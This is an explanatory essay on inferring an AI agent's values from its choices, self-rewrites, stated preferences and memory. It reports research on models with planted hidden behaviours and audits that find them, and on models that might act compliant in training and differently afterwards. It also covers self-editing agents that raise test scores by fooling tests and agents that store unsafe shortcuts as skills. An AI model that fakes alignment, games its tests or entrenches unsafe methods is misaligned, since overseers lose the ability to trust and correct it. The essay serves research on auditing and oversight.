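A self-model is especially useful evidence if the agent can rewrite itself, because the agent needs a self-model to choose its successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys obstacles to formalising good reasoning in agents that are part of their environment. It says that such agents must reason about themselves as physical systems, made of parts that can be modified and can work against each other.

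Before a CDT version of S replaces its program in the evening, it compares how many dollars the old and new programs would earn. An observer who can read this calculation sees which part of itself S is willing to change and which quantity it uses to judge the change. That quantity is a good candidate for what S values, though it would include any bonus a programmer had added to make CDT imitate EDT.

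Mistakes in a self-model can also become permanent. If H writes a successor from a description of itself that leaves out the number's influence, the successor will pay $30 whatever number it sees. H will have removed its bias without knowing it had one, but an agent like the party-goer might remove her enjoyment of company in the same way. An observer who has both programs can look for influences that are missing from the new one, then check whether the agent knew about them when it wrote its successor.

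### Causal graphs with mechanisms

Many agents have no self-model that an observer could read, but we can still ask which features of the world their policies respond to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

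The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a node for how each variable is determined: the mouse's policy for its choice, the slipperiness of the ice for its position, and the cheese's usual location for whether it gets the cheese. Arrows between these extra nodes show what the policy adapts to. If we put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this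 over many trials, it will start going left, so we draw an arrow from the cheese's usual location to the policy. If we leave the cheese alone but make the mouse slip 75% of the time, it will also go left, to end up on the right, so we draw an arrow from the slipperiness of the ice to the policy as well.

To find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut the links between variables. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The arrow from the cheese, however, remains even though nothing further in the graph depends on the cheese, and it disappears only if the mouse's choice has no effect. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow like this *terminal*.

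They prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments correctly recover the graph and label the agent's decisions and goals. One assumption is that every agent maximises expected utility whatever the experimenter changes, which means assuming a planner. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst option would go left and right on the same occasions as one that liked cheese and always chose the best, and its graph would have the same arrows.

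These experiments still use behaviour, but they vary the causes of a choice, which may stay constant throughout a log of ordinary choices. If we have the agent's code, we may also be able to draw some of the arrows by tracing which quantities affect its policy.

### Newcomb's problem as a mechanised graph

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) apply these graphs to Newcomb's problem in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. S's choice and the prediction both affect the payout. S's *decision rule*, the morning row of its table, affects its choice and, because the predictor has studied S's code, how she arrives at her prediction.

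The theories use this graph differently. A CDT agent considers an intervention that sets its choice directly. This cuts the choice off from the decision rule, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. An EDT agent conditions on its choice, which is evidence about its decision rule, and therefore about the prediction and the money. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, considers an intervention on the decision rule itself, which affects both the choice and the prediction.

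EDT and FDT agents both take one box in the original problem. To separate them, we can change the graph in two ways. Replacing the predictor with a coin removes the effect of the decision rule on the prediction. Giving the closed box a glass lid lets S see what the predictor did, which adds an arrow from the prediction to the choice. With the glass lid, the predictor fills the box only if she expects that S will take only that box when S sees it is full. The table shows what each agent does, assuming in the glass-lid case that the agent sees the million.

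| Agent | Closed lid, predictor | Closed lid, coin | Glass lid, predictor | Glass lid, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both | both | both | both |
| EDT | one | both | both | both |
| FDT | one | both | one | both |

Replacing the predictor with a coin never changes the CDT agent's policy, so that policy has no arrow from how the prediction is made. The EDT agent's policy has this arrow only when the lid is closed, and the FDT agent's policy has it whether the lid is open or closed. A fixed bonus for taking one box doesn't give a CDT agent's policy this arrow, because the bonus stays the same when a coin replaces the predictor.

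The FDT agent leaves $1,000 behind even when it can see the million, because this policy earns more on average. Agents that would take both boxes rarely find the million there, so they average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that takes only the million when it is there and both boxes when it isn't averages $990,010.

Next, we vary the sum in the open box, with the other box closed and the predictor back in place. If we replace the $1,000 with a $1,000 fine, the CDT agent leaves the open box behind. If we replace it with $990,000, the EDT and FDT agents take both boxes. All three policies therefore have an arrow from the money, and the agents differ only in how they respond to changes in the prediction. This separates their decision theories from their shared desire for money.

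An updateless version of CDT, which chooses a whole decision rule by the rule's causal effects, gives the same row of the table as FDT. The two differ in a prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical code. Physically altering one program's decision rule leaves the other's unchanged, so updateless CDT defects. An FDT agent instead considers what would happen if the shared code produced a different rule everywhere, and it cooperates. We can observe that an agent cooperates with its twin, but we can't carry out the intervention it considers, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say how to discover the effects of such an intervention by experiment, even in principle.

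Kenton and colleagues' procedure would also need changes to find the goals of every agent of this kind, because their assumptions rule out agents that exploit how their own decision rules affect others. In one of their examples, the first agent's choice affects the second agent's payoff but not its own, while the second agent's choice affects both payoffs. The first agent could gain by following a rule that leads the second to choose in the first agent's favor, but the procedure labels both the first agent's choice and its payoff as chance events.

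### When a rewrite removes the goal

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is cold. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is generally true of a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the thermostat with an agent that keeps succeeding when such mechanisms change, which would need a model of the world to keep track of them.

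A rewrite can leave S with a fixed habit and no goal. If S expects to play Newcomb's game only with the usual sums, it may write a program that always answers "one". This program will leave the open box behind even when it contains $990,000, because its policy doesn't depend on the money. Someone who examined only the program could not tell what goal S had when it wrote it. To find that goal, we have to begin the experiment in the evening, before S rewrites itself, tell S about the new sums, and see which program it writes.

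A more cautious S might store answers for familiar games and keep the old calculation for new ones. The program would then give no sign of wanting money until it met a new game. If S later deleted the old calculation to save space, only an earlier copy of the code would show what the stored answers were for. An observer should therefore keep a copy from before each rewrite.

The result also depends on which variables we include. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the terminal arrow comes from the mouse's position, and the mouse seems to like the right-hand square for its own sake. Similarly, if S wants money to build a hospital but we leave the hospital out of the graph, S seems to want money for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable counts as a goal only relative to the other variables in the graph.

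### Which part counts as the values

*An algorithm with preferences* treats what an entity wants as an interpretation of what it does, and possibly of the algorithm it follows. Someone interpreting an algorithm with no separate place for a goal rewrites it as a procedure that takes a goal as input, together with a goal to put in. If a programmer wrote a causal decision theory (CDT) routine that accepts any utility function and gave it one that counts dollars, the source code already has this division. If a compiler then merged the two parts to save time, the program would behave as before, but there would be several ways to divide it into a procedure and a goal.

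Labels in the code aren't enough to identify an agent's values, because a program can calculate a number called "utility" and never use it. We could add an assumption about how preferences behave, for instance that they change much more slowly than beliefs. This works for the original S, which may revise its opinion of the predictor every day and never change its dollar counter. But the hyperbolic discounter's successor has fixed weights of 1/11 and 1/12, and Son-of-CDT has a fixed cutoff at 7 a.m. on Monday. Under this assumption, both the weights and the cutoff would count as preferences, even if the weights began as a judgement about risk and the cutoff came from causal reasoning.

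Another approach is to choose the simplest division. Separating out goals often makes a description shorter. When two hockey teams change ends, it takes fewer words to say that each still wants to score against the other than to describe every player's movements again.

But the length of a description depends on the language. If "choose the largest" is a basic instruction, the shortest description of S may be that it maximises dollars. If "choose the smallest" is basic, it may be shorter to say that S minimises losses. The shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This bound is little help when the divisions we are comparing differ by only a few bits.

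### Values that are not a separate part

All these methods look for some part of the agent, or some variable it responds to, that we can call its values. In his essay *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen questions whether values are parts at all. He suggests that a value is "diasystemic", meaning it consists of aspects of many other elements of the mind rather than being a separate element.

Benson-Tilsen gives the example of friendship. People notice a friend in the street more readily than someone they barely know, and noticing a friend who has been drifting away can revive the friendship. Some activities are better with the friend, so taking them up again brings the friend to mind. He thinks that if we deleted everything that seems to be mere knowledge about the friend and left only a feeling of warmth, the feeling might quickly fade, because it would no longer lead back to the old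 ways of spending time together.

Even a liking for blueberries is hard to locate within a person. To like blueberries, she has to know what they are, which she learns by seeing and handling them, and her visual system then becomes quicker to pick them out. Benson-Tilsen argues against treating her eyes and hands as mere tools of a preference stored somewhere deeper, because the preference couldn't be about blueberries unless something filled the role of hands.

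He recognises that this may be a quirk of how humans evolved, and that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate. He claims firmly only that human values are diasystemic at present. The claim may not apply to an agent like S, which has a dollar counter. A trained neural network may be more like a person in this respect. Researchers can look inside one for goal-relevant information without first assuming a reward structure, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does. They then have to decide whether the agent wants what they have found or merely keeps track of it.

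Benson-Tilsen also describes values that are fairly separate but aren't naturally rankings of outcomes. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to decide the budget, whatever the budget turns out to be. We could work out a ranking afterwards from the parliament's decisions, but to get it in advance we might have to simulate the debates. A value like this can also be replaced as a mind develops. This happens if new ways of thinking give power to other values and the parliamentary process can't take account of them.

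Asking an agent to describe its values may change them too. In another of Benson-Tilsen's examples, a person concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing, and gains a new value by interpreting a part of herself in this way. If we define an agent's reward as the reward it models itself as having, the answer may therefore change after the agent thinks about the question.

An ordinary upgrade can change what an agent with values of this kind cares about. The preservation theorems treat the utility function as a separate item that an agent can protect while it improves everything else. But an agent might install a faster visual system that no longer picks out its friend in a crowd, and the friendship could lapse even though the agent never edited anything it would call a preference. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a trusted written record that someone is a good friend could be enough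 to state the value. The agent could write this record before the upgrade, but it would first have to know that the friendship depended on its visual system.

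## Applying the methods to language models and self-editing agents

No existing AI system is much like S, which has a dollar counter, follows a known decision theory and can replace its whole program. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called *weights*, that its developer sets by training. When the developer retrains it, the new weights reflect what the developer wanted, so we can't learn from them what the old model would have chosen to become. Some newer agents edit themselves, but they mostly edit the code, tools or memory around a language model whose weights stay fixed. None of the studies below shows a system that replaced its own decision theory.

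We therefore can't infer a real system's values from the successor it picked, as we could with S, but most of the other methods still apply. A language model is easier to study than S in one respect, because we can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point. But its training text discusses the tests, including decades of argument over Newcomb's problem, so an answer of "one box" may only repeat a common opinion. The tests also usually involve no real money, so the model's answer may not match what it would do.

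### Rankings from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and they put each pair to it in both orders. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is

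Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

Such a function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Preferences that run in a circle, like Maurice's, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%. The larger models also valued lotteries at close to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

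Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The good fit alone doesn't establish this, because a representation theorem only shows that an agent can be described as maximising something. More interestingly, they trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity, and in larger models the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities. This result might be useful to a realist about utility, though it is of no use to a constructivist. However, a model might represent how desirable people find each outcome without using that information to choose.

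Utility Engineering reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This figure comes from fitting a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the model's utility for saving N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(g/a), where g is the gap in b. A gap of 2.3 gives ten to one if a is 1, but a gap of 0.23 is enough if a is 0.1. So a high exchange rate may mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it favours that country slightly and hardly responds to the number of lives, which many people would call an error.

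In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it ranked some countries above others, much as before. When a five-point scale added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the elicitation method largely creates the preference.

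That may go too far. An indifferent model should split its forced choices about evenly, and GPT-4o didn't. It may have a weak tie-breaking habit that it drops when it can declare a tie, or developers may have trained it to disclaim a preference it acts on elsewhere. A model with only a tie-breaking habit should save eleven people from any country over ten from any other. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't estimate exchange rates, so their results don't show whether a neutral option would remove the ten-to-one figure.

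Khan and colleagues' other experiments give stronger reason for caution. They gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries. In a hiring exercise, the models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating moved the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer who used only one format would have reported a clear preference and been wrong about how the model would answer in the other. Khan and colleagues suggest that researchers register their designs in advance, but they don't claim that such surveys are worthless.

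Two of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments bear on self-modification. In one, they offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum after one to sixty months, and found that GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve. They took this as a sign that the models care a good deal about the long term. But hyperbolic discounters also reverse their plans, and the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would, because one of the two payments was always immediate. To find out, we would have to ask it to choose between payments in 12 and 13 months, then ask about the same two payments with the date in the prompt moved forward a year. If it switched to the earlier payment, its discount weights would depend on delay, like S's. If it didn't, they might be tied to calendar dates, like those of S's successor.

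Mazeika and colleagues also asked how models rank futures in which their preferences have reversed. A model that strongly prefers x to y and wants to keep its values should give a low utility to a future in which it prefers y. Larger models did this more consistently, as we would expect of agents that judge changes by their current utility function. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that present models resist being changed. A model that did want to protect its preferences might behave as its developers wished during training and differently afterwards, in which case its behaviour in training would be poor evidence of its values.

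### From stated preferences to play

A model's preference ranking can be coherent and still have little effect on what the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models and found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The paper also reports that these preferences can fail to motivate the models in other settings.

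Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate a language model's preferences and mistakes together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared interest, such as preserving a common resource. Their preference parameters measure how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters measure how far it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the better action, how inclined it is to repeat its actions, and how often it acts at random.

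A hypothetical fishing game shows why testing a model in several games helps to identify its values. Suppose the model values a catch at 2 and the environmental damage it causes at w, before discounting. The damage happens in the next round, which the model discounts by δ, so it fishes if δ × w is below 2. A model with w = 3 and δ = 0.5 fishes, and so does one with w = 1.5 and δ = 1. No choice with this timing can distinguish them, because both value the delayed damage at 1.5. If the damage happens immediately, the first model, which cares more about the environment, stops fishing, while the second continues.

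Abels and colleagues found that parameters fitted in one game helped to predict play in the others, while preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently do so. This suggests that their method measures something stable about how a model plays, but not necessarily that it correctly separates what the model wants from how it decides. They count discounting as part of how the model decides, but it could equally be part of what the model wants. They also treat a tendency to repeat actions as a departure from the model's preferences, although an agent might value sticking to a course. These are normative assumptions, and more games alone could not confirm them, because any reward is compatible with any policy if the planner is unknown.

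We also have to say whose preferences we are inferring, because they can change with the prompt. Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 written personas with different priorities, and the inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, even though the weights stayed the same. But models don't always adopt a persona accurately. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from real people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. Optimising the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. An observer should record the full prompt along with the model's name, since the same weights can act as many different agents.

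### Newcomb's problem as a test of language models

Caspar Oesterheld and others wrote a set of questions to find out how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, they reported in December 2024 that models that did better on decision theory and on general tests of ability were more likely to take one box.

The current version of the test is DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 that ask about the model's own attitude. Most are original, which reduces the chance that a model has memorised the answers. Random guessing gets 40% of the first group right. Separating the groups matters because a model that takes both boxes may endorse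 CDT, or may have tried to apply EDT and miscalculated. A model's choices between the theories therefore reveal little about its attitude unless it knows what each one recommends.

Anthropic ran the test on its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card*, a commentary on the results, describes an almost linear relationship across Claude models, with those that understood decision theory better giving the evidential answer more often. Yudkowsky suggested that the questions were measuring a trend towards some other pattern of decisions, since they can't directly test for functional decision theory. Opus 4.7 answers no when asked whether it endorses evidential decision theory.

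The benchmark's team supports part of this in its replies. The team says that EDT and FDT agree on nearly all the questions, so the trend fits either theory. But it also examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of these, so following FDT can't explain those disagreements. One of the 13 resembles the smoking lesion problem, and Opus 4.7 picked the equivalent of not smoking, which on the team's reading neither theory recommends.

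The team had left out some questions that mix decision theory with other concerns. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn Alice that a program she has written will make her agent reason causally rather than evidentially. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which is scored as the CDT answer. But a model could answer "no" because it thinks assistants shouldn't volunteer opinions on such matters, whatever its view of Newcomb's problem. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) ran DTBench on models trained to avoid risk. In its scoring, an answer can agree with both theories or neither, so a model that agrees with EDT 70% of the time doesn't necessarily agree with CDT the other 30%.

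The LessWrong post tried a simpler experiment, changing the stakes. Its author asked seven models from early 2026 for their personal answer to Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. The author then asked whether they would change their minds if the closed box could hold only $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation now favours taking both:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

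Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

An EDT agent that wanted money would take one box only if the predictor were right more than about 99.95% of the time. Yet only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Qwen declined to give a personal answer when the author asked it again. Claude Opus 4.5 assumed a reliable predictor and argued that one-boxing still yields a dollar more, which is correct if the predictor is perfect. Grok 4 did roughly the calculation above and still took one box.

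Grok's answer doesn't fit EDT and a desire for money. It looks more like a fixed attachment to one-boxing, similar to the CDT agent's bonus. The author calls it "more principled". The answer may also just be consistent with Grok's earlier one, since the author asked both questions in the same conversation.

All the models that answered the smoking lesion question chose to smoke. Together with one-boxing, this fits FDT, although defenders of EDT dispute that their theory forbids smoking. The author asked each question only once or a few times and says a proper test would need thousands of runs. Such a test could use the same variations as the test for S and present each version to the model in a new conversation.

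### Cooperation with a similar model

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated at or above a threshold between 60% and 80%.

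The answers at 0% similarity test the same thing as replacing the clone with a stranger in Schwarz's prisoner's dilemma, and they are evidence against a general concern for other players. A second language model classified the reasons the players gave in writing. Concern for the player's own payoff was prominent throughout, and concern for total welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners should cooperate became more common as similarity increased, appearing in up to 96% of cases. The written reasoning may not have produced the choices, but it agrees with the behaviour here, and both suggest that these six models cooperated because of how they decide.

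The score at which a model switches is weaker evidence of its values, because it also depends on the model's beliefs. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A model takes the similarity score X as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, but it still has to guess what the other player does otherwise. If it expects defection, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates when X is above 50%. If it expects the opposite of its own choice, defecting is worth X + 3 × (1 − X) = 3 − 2X, so it cooperates only when X is above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found models making each assumption, though defection was the more common one.

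The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, and it tended to reason, as CDT does, that it couldn't influence the other player's choice. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, which no simple combination of decision theory and preference explains.

Some of the six are also less consistent than they appear. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that came from random noise. A score known to be noise gives a model no evidential reason to respond to it, so an experiment of this kind has to check what the model believes about the score. The word "similarity" may also explain some of the cooperation, since some models cooperated much less when Kundu and colleagues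 described the same information as a measure of difference.

### Audits with a known answer

In all these studies, nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular flaw and asking someone else to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent talks to the model over several turns and then tries to name the behaviour. The researchers compared what the agent found using different tools. Black-box tools only change how the agent questions the model, such as by writing the opening words of the model's reply. White-box tools inspect or alter the model's internal activity.

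The investigator succeeded most often when a helper model produced many varied prompts for the black-box tools. This is a little surprising, because access to an agent's internals should add to what we can learn from its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026), whose title refers to models with deliberately planted flaws, suggests two reasons why it may not. First, conversation works well if the model will tell you the answer. How often a model mentioned its planted bias correlated at 0.79 with how often a black-box audit found it. Second, the paper discusses evidence that white-box tools can give an investigator useful information without improving its conclusion. In the paper's own audits, the investigator had 15 turns and each use of an internal tool used up two, so the tool had to be more useful than two questions to be worth using.

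These results show which tools work on planted flaws with current investigators. They are weaker evidence about goals that a model acquired by itself and never mentions. An audit also counts as a success once the investigator names the behaviour. If a model always recommends one brand of medicine, the investigator doesn't have to determine whether the model wants that brand to sell or wrongly believes that it works best. Someone trying to correct the model would need to know which, and could start to find out by giving it good evidence that the medicine doesn't work.

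### Agents that edit their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses testing instead of proof. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one as a parent, has that agent edit its own code, and evaluates the result. An agent can change its own components, but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

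S judges a new program by its own utility function, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine the parent writes the edit but the fixed rules around it determine which agents have descendants. If an edit raised an agent's test score by fooling the test, those rules could favour it even if the parent had only been trying to write better code. After many generations, the surviving agents would be evidence mainly of what the rules reward.

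Most edits to a coding agent are probably changes in competence. If an agent gives itself a better tool for editing files, it can do the same jobs with fewer mistakes. If it starts writing three solutions and submitting the one with the highest score, it has changed its procedure, and the score could introduce a new goal. We could check this by giving the parent and child versions of the agent a job where the highest-scoring solution is clearly not what the user asked for. If the child submits that solution and the parent would not have, more than the agent's competence has changed.

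Later systems let agents change more. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that in the original machine, a fixed, handwritten mechanism generates the instructions for each self-edit. Its own system puts that mechanism into the same editable program as the rest of the agent, so an agent can change how it decides what to change. This is somewhat closer to S's position in the evening, although the agent revises a method for improving code, not a rule for weighing probabilities. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines. An agent that does poorly could then be worth keeping because its descendants do well, which makes its survival even weaker evidence of its own aims.

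In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), agents base their edits on comparisons across tasks and lineages, whereas agents in earlier systems usually worked from one recent failure. The archive is the most useful feature for an observer because it stores each variant's source code and test results in a family tree. Anyone with access to the archive and the underlying language model could run an ancestor and its descendant on the same new problem, so a similar archive would have helped us study S.

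### Lessons saved in memory

An agent can also change a great deal without editing its code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They found it even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and they introduced security flaws when they made and reused tools. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists the four routes to misevolution in that study as the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

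A security flaw in a tool the agent built is most likely a lapse in competence. If the agent fixes the flaw when someone points it out, we have little reason to think the agent wanted it. Memory is harder to interpret. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the problem arises when the agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones that most resemble its current task.

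Suppose an agent that handles complaints once gave an unrequested refund, got a five-star rating and saved the exchange. It now gives refunds constantly. It may have come to want high ratings. It may copy whichever saved example most resembles the current complaint, without weighing the options. Or it may still want to follow the shop's policy and have inferred from the example that the policy allows these refunds. Two experiments distinguish between these explanations.

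| What we tell the agent | Wants ratings | Copies the nearest example | Mistakes the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop policy forbids these refunds | Keeps refunding | Keeps refunding | Stops |
| Nobody will rate this conversation | Stops | Keeps refunding | Keeps refunding |

Deleting the saved exchange can't distinguish the three explanations, because the old behaviour returns under all of them if the weights haven't changed and nothing else in memory has the same effect. Deletion does show where the change came from, and the existing evidence is weak on this point. *SEABench* (2026) points out that Shao and colleagues compared overall safety before and after self-improvement but didn't trace particular failures to particular changes, so some of the failures might have happened anyway. The paper offers a benchmark that follows agents with fixed weights over longer periods to try to trace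 failures to the changes that caused them.

A good time to examine an agent's values is when it saves something for later use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies agents that succeed at a task in an unsafe way and store the method as a reusable skill. Each later use can seem like ordinary competence, because the agent is only applying a skill that has worked before. As with the small errors of a bounded agent, inspecting one step may not reveal how far the agent will go. The paper's safeguard therefore checks skills both when the agent writes them and when it reuses them. At both points, an observer could also run the agent with and without the new skill on a task where a safe method works too. If the agent takes the safe method when reminded that one exists, the skill was probably a shortcut. If it keeps choosing the unsafe method when both are equally easy, it may have come to prefer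 that method.
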